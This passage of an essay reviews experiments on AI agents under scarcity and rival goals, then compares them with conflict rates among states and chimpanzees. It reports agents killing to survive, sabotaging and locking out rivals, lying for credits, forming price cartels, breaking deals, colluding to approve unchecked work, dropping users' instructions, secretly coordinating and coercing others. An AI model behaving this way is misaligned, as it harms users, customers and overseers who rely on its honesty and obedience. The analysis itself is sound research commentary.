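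The link between model size and attacking is weak, even if the rates are accurate. GPT-4o attacked and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did not, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are also large, never attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro under the ordinary instructions. The company that made the model, or how it trained the model, may matter more than size.

The instructions may also have encouraged violence. Masumori and Ikegami told the agents that they could "attack and kill" others to get their energy, and the form that each agent filled in at every step had a line for naming a victim. They also tried milder wording, such as "attack" alone, and saw similar behaviour. But every version offered the attack as an option, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would think of killing without being given that option. The option alone can't explain the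 attacks either, since five of the eight models had it and never used it.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o became less aggressive with the sentence about a game because it no longer treated its survival as at stake. That is possible, but the ordinary instructions already describe a world of coordinates and energy points, which looks much like a game. The sentence may instead have led the model to imitate a different kind of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked at the same rate with or without the sentence.

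Another test set survival against a task. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, GPT-4o complied every time. When the path crossed poison described in the instructions as soon fatal, GPT-4o complied in a third of trials. An agent that cares only about the treasure still has a reason to avoid the poison if it expects to die before reaching the treasure, as the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts, so these results don't necessarily show an instinct overriding an order.

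GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into lethal poison every time someone asked them to. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had attacked in half of the trials without food, so it sometimes killed to live a little longer. A general drive to survive doesn't explain both results. It is safer to conclude that extreme scarcity can lead some language-model agents to kill even when nobody has given them a goal that requires it, and that most of the models in this experiment did not kill.

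### Five societies for fifteen days

Hunger lasts only a few dozen steps in that test, which leaves no time for grudges or institutions to develop. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same ten roles, such as risk researcher and conflict mediator. The agents could choose from more than 120 actions, including punching someone, stealing and setting fire to a building, although the rules banned these three.

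Agents had to keep spending credits to recharge their energy and stay alive. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also propose new laws, which passed with 70 percent support. The crime figures below come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web page about the study, and count only successful punches, thefts and arsons.

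| Model running the agents | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Voting on proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 percent in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, with regular dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead in about 4 days | 183 | Few proposals before everyone died |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 | No votes |
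| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any town, and the most disagreement |

A town's level of violence did not determine whether its agents survived. The Gemini town was the most violent, yet everyone in it lived. The Grok town had about the same number of crimes per day, roughly 46, but died out within days. The GPT-5-mini town was almost peaceful, yet everyone died because the agents didn't do what was necessary to stay alive.

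This is possible because no agent could kill another directly. An agent died only if it ran out of energy or the agents voted to remove it. Theft could push a victim towards starvation but a punch could not, so agents could fight constantly and survive as long as they kept recharging. One agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. The number of crimes is therefore weak evidence of whether agents were fighting for survival.

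Much of the violence wasn't about resources either. In the mixed town, only 24 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues break down by agent were thefts. (They don't explain why this total is lower than the 352 on the company's page.) Burning a building gave the arsonist no energy or credits. But the instructions gave agents another motive. Each agent had to keep up its "influence", which the instructions said it could do by punching or intimidating others, although they added that violence was a crime. They also told every agent that its ultimate goal was to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". Despite its name, the conflict mediator's role was to create productive conflict, including through physical confrontation.

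Emergence World is therefore poor evidence about what agents would do without such encouragement. But agents in the Claude town had the same instructions and committed no crimes, so the encouragement wasn't enough to make every society violent.

Early retaliation may have made things worse in the Grok town. On the first day, an agent called Blackbox punched the conflict mediator, Anchor, and Anchor hit back within the same minute. About an hour later a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and then stole from it, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. The exchange resembles the cycle of retaliation between two Tit for Tat players.

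The agents in the Claude town were peaceful, but they competed for credits by deceiving each other. Akkil and colleagues checked what agents told each other against the record of credits, and found 18 messages in which a Claude agent falsely claimed to have no credits left and asked for some. This was more than in any other town, though a lie sent to five agents counted five times. The town's nearly unanimous voting may also be less healthy than it looks, since Akkil and colleagues describe approval above 85 percent as a rubber stamp.

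### The mixed town

The mixed town could show whether peaceful agents stay peaceful among violent ones. Three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown, or 91 percent. The third, Anchor, committed only three, even though its role called for conflict more openly than theirs did. Neither the model nor the role alone explains this difference.

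The two Claude agents committed three offences between them in 8,168 actions. All three were by Kade, the risk researcher, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, which didn't stop Flora. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that agents adopt the norms of those around them, but it looks more like retaliation because Kade acted only against the agent that had harmed it.

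Influence may have worked in the other direction too. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4 percent in the mixed one, and Akkil and colleagues think better-behaved neighbours restrained them. However, some of the improvement may have come from giving Grok different roles. Grok ran all ten roles in its own town, including Anchor and Flora, which were involved in the first day's fighting, but Gemini ran those two in the mixed town.

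Crime in the mixed town levelled off when seven of the ten agents had died, Emergence AI reports. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but the plateau is weak evidence of that, because three survivors have fewer opportunities to commit crimes and fewer possible victims.

The differences between the towns also call for caution. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but show the results of only one representative run. They say the general pattern was the same each time and the exact numbers varied, but they don't say by how much. The ten agents in a town constantly affect each other, so a town is closer to one observation than to ten, and an early punch could change the rest of the run. They also chose cheaper models instead of each company's best. One run is enough to show that a violent society can survive and a peaceful one can die out,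 but not to measure how violent each model tends to be.

### Scarcity without weapons

Agents can do badly under scarcity even if they have no way to attack. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven very small language models that shared a resource, as electric cars might share a few chargers. In each round, each agent either requested one unit or held back, and the system overloaded if requests exceeded capacity.

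The agents were not given the capacity or the number of other agents. Each model received only the number of agents that had made requests in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Johnson's program then calculated the probability, according to that model, that there would be room. A setting between 0 and 1 determined whether the agent followed this forecast or went against it. If the probability was 80 percent, an agent with a setting of 1 made a request 80 percent of the time, and one with a setting of 0 did so 20 percent of the time.

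Johnson compared several versions of this population. In the simplest, every agent made requests at random, at a rate that matched average demand to capacity. More sophisticated versions used different models, let agents adjust their settings after good or bad results, and finally sorted them into groups with similar settings. With less than about one unit of capacity for every two agents, the simplest population overloaded the system least. With more, the sophisticated populations did better and almost eliminated overload. This threshold was about the same with 7, 11 and 15 agents.

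The sizes of the groups help explain this. Seven agents usually split into three that followed their forecasts, three that went against them, and one on its own. When one group of three made requests, the other tended to hold back, so demand was often three or four units, which exceeds a capacity of two but not a capacity of four. When the resource was scarce, grouping reduced overload, by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of two, because all seven agents were less likely to make requests at once.

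With only one unit for seven agents, the favoured agents won in 84.2 percent of rounds while the system overloaded in 91.5 percent. Johnson compares this to *Lord of the Flies*, William Golding's novel about stranded boys who split into hostile groups, and says that individuals gain most from group dominance when the collective result is worst. But an agent could win either by making a request when there was room or by holding back when there wasn't. There was room in only 8.5 percent of rounds, so at least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points came from rounds in which the favoured agents held back during an overload and got nothing from the resource.

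The groups are also weak evidence that AI agents form hostile factions on their own, because Johnson programmed the rules for joining and leaving them. No agent could attack, steal or die. The overloads are a failure of coordination. For comparison, seven agents that each made a request at random, with a one-in-seven chance per round, would overload a single unit in only about 26 percent of rounds.

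Larger models had similar trouble in a companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026). Four agents competed for two units and were told how many agents and units there were. The system overloaded in 72.5 percent of rounds with larger commercial models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8 percent with smaller ones. If each agent had decided by coin flip, it would have overloaded in 31.25 percent. Agents that reason alike can all make a request at the same moment, whereas coin flips are independent.

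Mori and Johnson warn that the experimenters may also have given the larger and smaller models different personalities or added different amounts of randomness. Personality alone could have a large effect. When three agents competed for one unit, the system overloaded in 25 percent of rounds with instructions that made them all cautious and in 89 percent with instructions that made them all optimistic.

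The agents in these two studies could not talk to each other. Agents in GovSim could, and Piatti and colleagues found that communication reduced overuse of the resource by 21 percent. When resources become scarcer, agents may therefore need better communication before they need weapons, though talking helps only if they do what they say.

### Can a few cooperative agents change the rest?

A group may also become more cooperative if it adds members that are good at persuading others. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on examples of cooperative arguments and placed copies of it, called "seeds", among untrained agents. Two teams of five played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and each team discussed its move before voting. With one seed on the team, cooperation rose from 24.8 to 62.2 percent. When the seed could state its vote but not argue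 for it, the rate was 38 percent, so most of the increase came from its arguments.

Persuasion can also undermine cooperation. A single seed agent trained to argue for defection cut a team's cooperation rate from 62 to 13 percent. Piatti and colleagues had found a milder effect in GovSim. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four established agents, the share of runs in which the resource lasted fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, although in some runs the established agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

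Hsing and colleagues then moved their agents to a world where they could starve. A hundred agents lived on a grid with two foods, sugar and spice. Each agent needed both, but half used up sugar faster and half spice, so they could help each other by trading. After agreeing on a trade, either side could cheat by not handing over its part. When the researchers told all the agents to exploit others, trained agents completed 91.5 percent of their trades and untrained ones 21.6 percent. Among agents that died of hunger or old age, 85 percent of the trained ones died of old age, compared with 13 percent of the untrained ones.

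This comparison is between a population made up entirely of trained agents and one with none, so it shows that training can make agents cooperate under pressure, even against their instructions, but not that a few trained agents can make the rest cooperate. A separate test with neutral agents addressed that question. Without seed agents, the neutral agents completed about half of their trades with each other in the first 20 steps but only 18 percent in steps 61 to 80, and three quarters of them starved. Agents with few successful trades became more self-interested, which presumably made their next trade harder. They could not attack each other, but mistrust still left many of them without food that a neighbour could have supplied.

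When a fifth of the population were seeds, trade between neutral agents in those later steps was even rarer, at 10 percent. It rose to 30 percent when two fifths were seeds and to 55 percent when half were. Hsing and colleagues think seeds spread cooperation more easily in the team game because everyone on a team hears their arguments at once. In the trading world, a neutral agent meets others one at a time and may lose trust before meeting enough cooperative ones.

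## Experiments that give AI agents incompatible or rival goals

AI agents with all the energy they need can still come into conflict if people give them orders that they cannot all carry out. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran the most direct test of this, reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). It gave three copies of one model, each with its own computer, orders to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth computer. Each copy had to use a different programming language, so only one could succeed, and at first no copy knew that the others existed. Anthropic gave them four hours per episode and ran 120 episodes with each model.

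In every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own work as a rival's. Their mistake was understandable, because an agent that keeps finding its work undone can't easily tell whether another agent is hostile or just following different instructions. Once it retaliated, its rivals had good reason to think it was hostile too. These copies were as alike as Tennenholtz's cooperating programs, but at first they didn't know whom they were dealing with.

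The agents had no orders about survival or power, but they fought for control of the fourth computer because they needed it to finish the job, much as the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts.

### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed to a resolution. The rest were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98 percent) ended in a truce, and Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or stayed unsettled, as dozens did. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were settled within two hours.

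Truces usually began when an agent realized that the others had conflicting orders and no ill will toward it. Agents then apologized to each other in writing, removed their hostile programs, explained the problem and asked for a human to step in. "I behaved badly," one Opus 4.8 agent wrote, adding that its peers had behaved with integrity. Non-binding messages, which game theorists call cheap talk, can have a similar calming effect in Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races.

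But understanding each other's orders didn't settle which language would win. Calling a human settled it by bringing in an authority, so the agents were no longer in a state of anarchy. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled it themselves with a contest to see whose version of the program ran best. The Rust agent, which expected to do well, looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but still favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". It won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave up control of the program.

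The contest served the same purpose as Powell's lottery, and the losers accepted the result without being forced to, perhaps because losing meant only that their task went unfinished. But they also abandoned their users' instructions to keep a deal the agents had made among themselves, so agents can make peace with each other in a way that fails the people they work for.

The 98 percent also includes episodes in which Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents first ended the conflict by locking their rivals out, and only later reversed this and made peace. Giving up a victory suggests that these agents were not merely waiting for a chance to win. But their rivals depended on that change of mind, and might have had no way to recover without it. Anthropic concludes that agents that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can be quicker to use force.

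### What the researchers built in

The researchers gave the agents opposing goals and enough access to lock each other out, so the experiment shows how a conflict between such agents develops and how newer models get out of it, but not how often one would start. Anthropic based the design on behaviour it had seen in real deployment, so the situation isn't far-fetched. However, all the agents were Claude models, and three copies of one model may make the same mistake, or agree to the same truce, more readily than three different models would.

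Similar agents worked together well when they shared a goal. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 pieces of open-source software and to review each other's findings. The group of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, and some members specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Agents working separately found 21, but they used about a quarter as much computation and had a smaller area to search. Within that area, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per unit of computation.

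Sharing a workspace was harder. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game, the older models kept making conflicting changes and then abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. Agents with enough room can avoid conflict by keeping apart, but the three agents rewriting one program could not.

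The Claude models were not generally suspicious, either. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not told about the liar but could catch it by comparing the reports, which overlapped. At the highest rate of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. So agents that wrongly saw enemies in one experiment trusted a liar in another. Their mistrust seems to depend more on the situation than on any settled view of other agents.

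### Rivals that stop competing

Sellers of the same product also have opposed interests, because a customer who buys from one does not buy from another. Suppose four sellers each pay 10 for an item, and 100 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all four charge 14, each sells 25 items and makes 100. If one drops its price to 13.99, it sells all 100 items and makes 399. In a single round, this incentive to undercut pushes prices down towards 10. In repeated rounds, high prices can last if one undercut would end them for good, but each seller must value profit in the next round at least about three quarters as much as profit in the present one, or seven eighths as much if there are eight sellers.

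Anthropic put three to eight agents in a game of this kind and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels.

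These agents competed for the same customers and avoided a costly conflict without any authority to enforce their agreement, which counts against the claim that rivals must fight. But their cartel raised prices for buyers, who had no part in the agreement.

### Promises and betrayals in Vending-Bench Arena

Longer contests leave more time for a deal to break down. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models each start with $500 and run machines at the same location.

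In July 2026 the competitors were Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to the news site TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026). Undercutting the others by a cent would be much more profitable if customers always chose the cheapest machine. Three sellers splitting 90 customers equally at $2.15 would each make $19.50, while a seller that won all 90 at $2.14 would make $57.60.

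Andon Labs counted eleven broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi but did not tell it for a week, during which both of Kimi's rivals undercut its prices. Opus 5 also became a wholesaler and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes similar aims in an earlier model, Anthropic's Fable 5, which planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship". This is a fairly literal struggle for power, but the plan required the rival to stay in business. A company has less reason to ruin a customer whose prices it controls than a competitor whose sales it wants.

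Collusion varied considerably between versions of Claude. Futurism described an early Arena contest in which Opus 4.6 formed a cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, though less than earlier models did. Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

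Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes four games in which the three models competed without colluding. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three models still deceived their suppliers, and Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals.

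The rules and the goal were much the same in July and September, yet the competitors behaved very differently. Training therefore seems to strongly affect how AI systems treat rivals, although the opponents had also changed and there were only a few games. Models may also behave this way because they know that the business is a simulation. Petersson of Andon Labs replies, according to TechFeed, that nobody has shown that AI models can tell a test from real operations as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

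### Alliances against everyone else

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) studied alliances whose victims were fellow players, not outsiders as in price cartels. They offered one of four agents a secret advantage that it could share with a partner of its choice, either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints. In the standard offer, they told the agent that the advantage was unfair to the others. Both the agent and its chosen partner could refuse without penalty.

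The offers came in two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. A player that loses a challenge runs a growing risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players gather apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five steps.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both advantages at least 98 percent of the time, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. But acceptance depended very heavily on how the offer was worded, as the rates for the private channel show.

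| Model | Offer says it is unfair | Neutral wording | Offer raises ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% |

The acceptances and refusals do not seem to reflect a fixed disposition towards rivals. The goal also mattered for GPT-4.1, whose acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 percent when Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, though it still accepted the channel every time. The eight open-weight models did not change their behaviour. An agent in a game about lying may also treat a secret partner as part of the game, so the high acceptance rates are weak evidence of what it would do in a workplace.

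One agent's refusal could protect everyone. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the hints in 97 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95 percent, but Claude turned them down. As a result, only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's offers and 5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's led to a working alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small models continue playing with the advantages they had accepted. In Liar's Bar, allies with a private channel challenged other players' claims 30.7 percent of the time, down from 97.6 percent, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. Almost three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. The strategic hints included an instruction to spare allies, but not to make this promise. In Cleanup, the earnings of players outside the alliance fell almost to zero. The two allies avoided conflict with each other and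 did better at the others' expense, much as evolved strategies with a secret handshake cooperate only with their own kind.

*Colosseum* (2026) reports that most models tended to collude when researchers gave them a secret channel, but that they often agreed on a plan in writing and then did not follow it. Researchers who read only the messages would overestimate how much such agents act together.

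### Cooperation that outlives its reward

If agents cooperate only until fighting serves them better, they should stop when cooperation no longer benefits them. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that checked each other's work. The agents could not satisfy the rule for checking, and they earned a reward for approving the work anyway, so they learned to approve it unchecked. After Cahyono told them that the reward had stopped, pairs built on three recent models often kept approving unchecked work, and a penalty made no significant difference.

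When Cahyono replaced one member of a pair, the remaining agent still approved unchecked work, while the newcomer did so only if the reward was still in place. Wiping the agents' memory ended the habit every time. Repairing the fault that had made proper checking impossible also ended it, even with memory intact. The agents seem to have acted more on their shared history than on a calculation of what each approval was worth. This fits Wendt's view of how agents become friends, although the friendship here took the form of approving bad work.

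Some agents have gone further and given up their own chances for others. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to work alone on a separate test, found a way to exchange messages. Much of what followed, including an attack on an outside company, was not part of any planned experiment. But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and private reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which shows how they treated each other.

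The agents wanted to learn how their tests were scored, but some of the trials that might reveal this would probably cause the agent running them to fail its own test. A few agents recruited volunteers, especially among agents with little time left. One agent with a large remaining budget worried about wasting it. Others urged it on, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter reminded it of its commitment and said the result would save hundreds. The agent decided that fairness required it to go ahead.

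These sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because many volunteers believed that the scorer would reject their work whatever they did and thought they had little left to lose. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up the check they feared, so some may have given up more than they realised. The agents were also not direct rivals, since one could succeed without another failing.

Still, an agent that cared only about its own test could have let others take the risks and used what they learned. METR noticed no such free-riding, but it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents sharing equipment had no authority over them, and they developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage its use. These signals did not always work, and coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

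In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin suggests three possible reasons for the sacrifices. Training may make AI systems so agreeable that they give in to pressure. They may imitate the solidarity in human writing. Or their training may have rewarded whole teams, so that losing one member for the good of the rest led to a higher reward. The recruiters' success suggests that pressure mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents reasoned about helping their peers without a recruiter pushing them.

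People are quick to call such behaviour collusion. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a forum post, observes that people used the term here even though the agents rarely tried to hide from humans. The label matters little to the question of whether agents must fight. These agents gave up what they should protect according to the common-means premise, and they did it for others that could not return the favour once their run was over.

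### When every player thinks alike

Similar agents don't always treat each other so well. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their total reward. A player that knows its partner will always make the same move can choose only between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so it should cooperate, but these agents didn't act on their similarity. Anthropic gives no rates for this game, so the result is weak evidence of how often such a collapse happens.

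Similarity between agents also did harm when they competed for a shared computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Agents with no other way to coordinate began to send requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. The system could become almost useless without any agent intending to harm the others.

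Models from different companies have behaved differently in tournaments. In 2025 Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and classic strategies such as Tit for Tat. Successful strategies became more common from one stage to the next, and the chance that a match would end after each round varied between tournaments. The language models were competitive with the classic strategies. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative partners and punished defectors, while Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to return to cooperation after a partner had exploited it. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which hurt them badly among hostile players.

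The chance of another round explains part of the difference. In one tournament each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last, so the next round counted only a quarter as much as the present one, too little to sustain cooperation with the usual payoffs. If Gemini's only aim was to score well, it was right to defect much more in short matches. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when, in theory, they had no selfish reason to. In other experiments, Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected even once. All these models are now old, and results from Vending-Bench suggest that a single update can change how a model treats its rivals.

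### Threats and simulated nuclear crises

Agents can also try to get their way by threatening each other. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes a test of what an AI manager does to get an AI subordinate to do a task. All the models except Anthropic's made threats. Models were more coercive when told they were managers than when the two agents were peers, but as managers they also showed more signs of suspecting a test.

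In 2026, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out attacks on the other country were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever conceded or withdrew, even when losing badly. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give in. Conflict sped up when both sides had a record of doing what they said, which fits Clifton's warning that two agents can commit themselves to incompatible demands.

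The models had distinct styles here too. Claude did what it said it would while the stakes were low, which built trust, and then went further than it had announced once they were high. Gemini was erratic. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended crises and often lost them, but escalated sharply when it knew the game would end at a set time. The theory of repeated games predicts this behavior in players that know which round is the last.

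This is the most warlike result in any of these experiments, and also the one that depends most on the experiment's design. Payne cast the models as leaders in a confrontation that had already begun, the scenario supplied the stakes, and using a nuclear weapon destroyed nothing real. Much of the writing about such crises is strategy and fiction in which somebody escalates, and the models may have been continuing that kind of story. Mythos 5 agents that could actually lock each other out of a computer nearly always ended with a truce. But they were also newer models with far less at stake, so the two experiments can't show whether the danger comes from the models or from the situations people put them in.

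## The record of animals, human groups and states

People record wars but rarely record that two neighbours stayed at peace for another year, so a list of wars makes fighting look normal, however rare it was. To test whether agents that share a space must fight, researchers need to know how many pairs could have fought and what share of them did. Suppose 1,000 pairs of neighbours live side by side for 50 years, and 25 of the pairs fight one war each. A historian would have 25 wars to write about, but the chance that a given pair started a war in a given year would be only 5 in 10,000.

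### Ethnic groups and states

The political scientists Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, counted outbreaks of violence between neighbouring ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 1979. On average, about 5 in 10,000 pairs had a recorded outbreak in any year. At that rate, a pair has about a 5 percent chance of fighting within a century. A group with five neighbours has a 22 percent chance of fighting at least one of them in that time, if the risks are independent.

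The true rate was probably higher, because small clashes in remote places often go unrecorded. These groups also lived under governments, so the anarchy premise held only in part, though many of the governments were new and weak. Fearon and Laitin think informal rules did much to keep the peace, and they describe two ways such rules can work. In the first, everyone expects a quarrel between two individuals to spread rapidly to their groups, and fear of this makes people careful. This looks much like armed waiting, but the second way does not, because people ignore an offence by an outsider when they expect the outsider's own group to punish it.

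By a rough estimate, any two given states rarely go to war with each other. *Dyadic Models of Conflict*, an online guide to the statistics of war, gives 1,836,630 combinations of two states and a year between 1816 and 2014. It counts each pair twice, once for each possible attacker, so there are about 918,000 pair-years. The Correlates of War project, the usual source for such data, lists about 95 wars between states in nearly the same period. Some, such as the world wars, involved many pairs, but even if 500 pairs went to war in all, the rate would be only about 5 per 10,000 pair-years.

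This figure makes states look more peaceful than they are, because most pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, could hardly fight if they tried. Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 on seven conditions and found that being neighbours mattered most for war. Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, found that disputes over territory generally made war more likely. Sharing a space is therefore dangerous, as the claim predicts. If neighbours ran 20 times the average risk estimated above, they would have a 1 percent chance of war each year, which is low but adds up over centuries.

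Few of these wars destroyed a state. Wars over a province or a government have been much more common. According to the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, about a third of the states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 lost their independence, roughly three quarters of them by force. Hardly any of those forcible losses came after 1945.

### Chimpanzees

Among animals, chimpanzees provide some of the best evidence for the claim. Each community defends a territory, and its members sometimes patrol the border silently in a close group. According to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, most contact between communities is by calls at a distance. But face-to-face meetings are hostile, and some end in a killing.

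In *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) combined the records of 18 chimpanzee communities, observed for a total of 426 years. They listed 152 killings in 15 of the communities, although 53 of these killings were only suspected. In 62 of the other 99, killer and victim came from different communities. That is about one such killing for every seven years of observing a community.

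The attacking chimpanzees rarely took much risk. In the median attack between communities, they outnumbered the defenders by eight to one. This fits the "imbalance of power" explanation that chimpanzees kill rivals when superior numbers make it safe. Under bargaining theory, another reason would be that chimpanzees have no way to offer a stronger neighbour part of their territory in return for peace.

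Some researchers, including the anthropologist Brian Ferguson, instead blame killings among chimpanzees on people, who have cut down forests, brought diseases and fed some of the animals. Wilson and colleagues compared the two explanations and found that a model based on population density and the number of adult males had 6.8 times as much support as one based on human disturbance. Chimpanzees at Bossou, the site people had changed most, killed no other chimpanzees. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo in Uganda, a relatively undisturbed forest where nobody had fed the chimpanzees.

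The details are less certain because they depend on which data are included. When the researchers excluded Ngogo, only population density still had a clear effect. When they added suspected killings or data from bonobos, only the number of males did. Wilson and colleagues treat high density as a sign of plentiful food, so killing seems to have been more common where the forest was richer. Scarcity could still be a cause, because a rich forest can fill up with chimpanzees until each has little food to spare. Predicting violence therefore requires knowing how many animals want the food as well as how much there is.

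The Ngogo chimpanzees seem to have benefited from killing their neighbours. Between 1998 and 2008 they killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 they moved into that area, enlarging their territory by 22 percent. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41 to 8 percent.

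More fruit could have had the same effect, but Wood and colleagues found no increase in the proportion of trees bearing fruit. They think the extra land fed the mothers better and that weakened neighbours killed fewer infants. This is a before-and-after comparison of one community, so something else may have changed at the same time. Still, it is the most direct evidence that natural selection can favour animals that kill their neighbours.

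### The split at Ngogo

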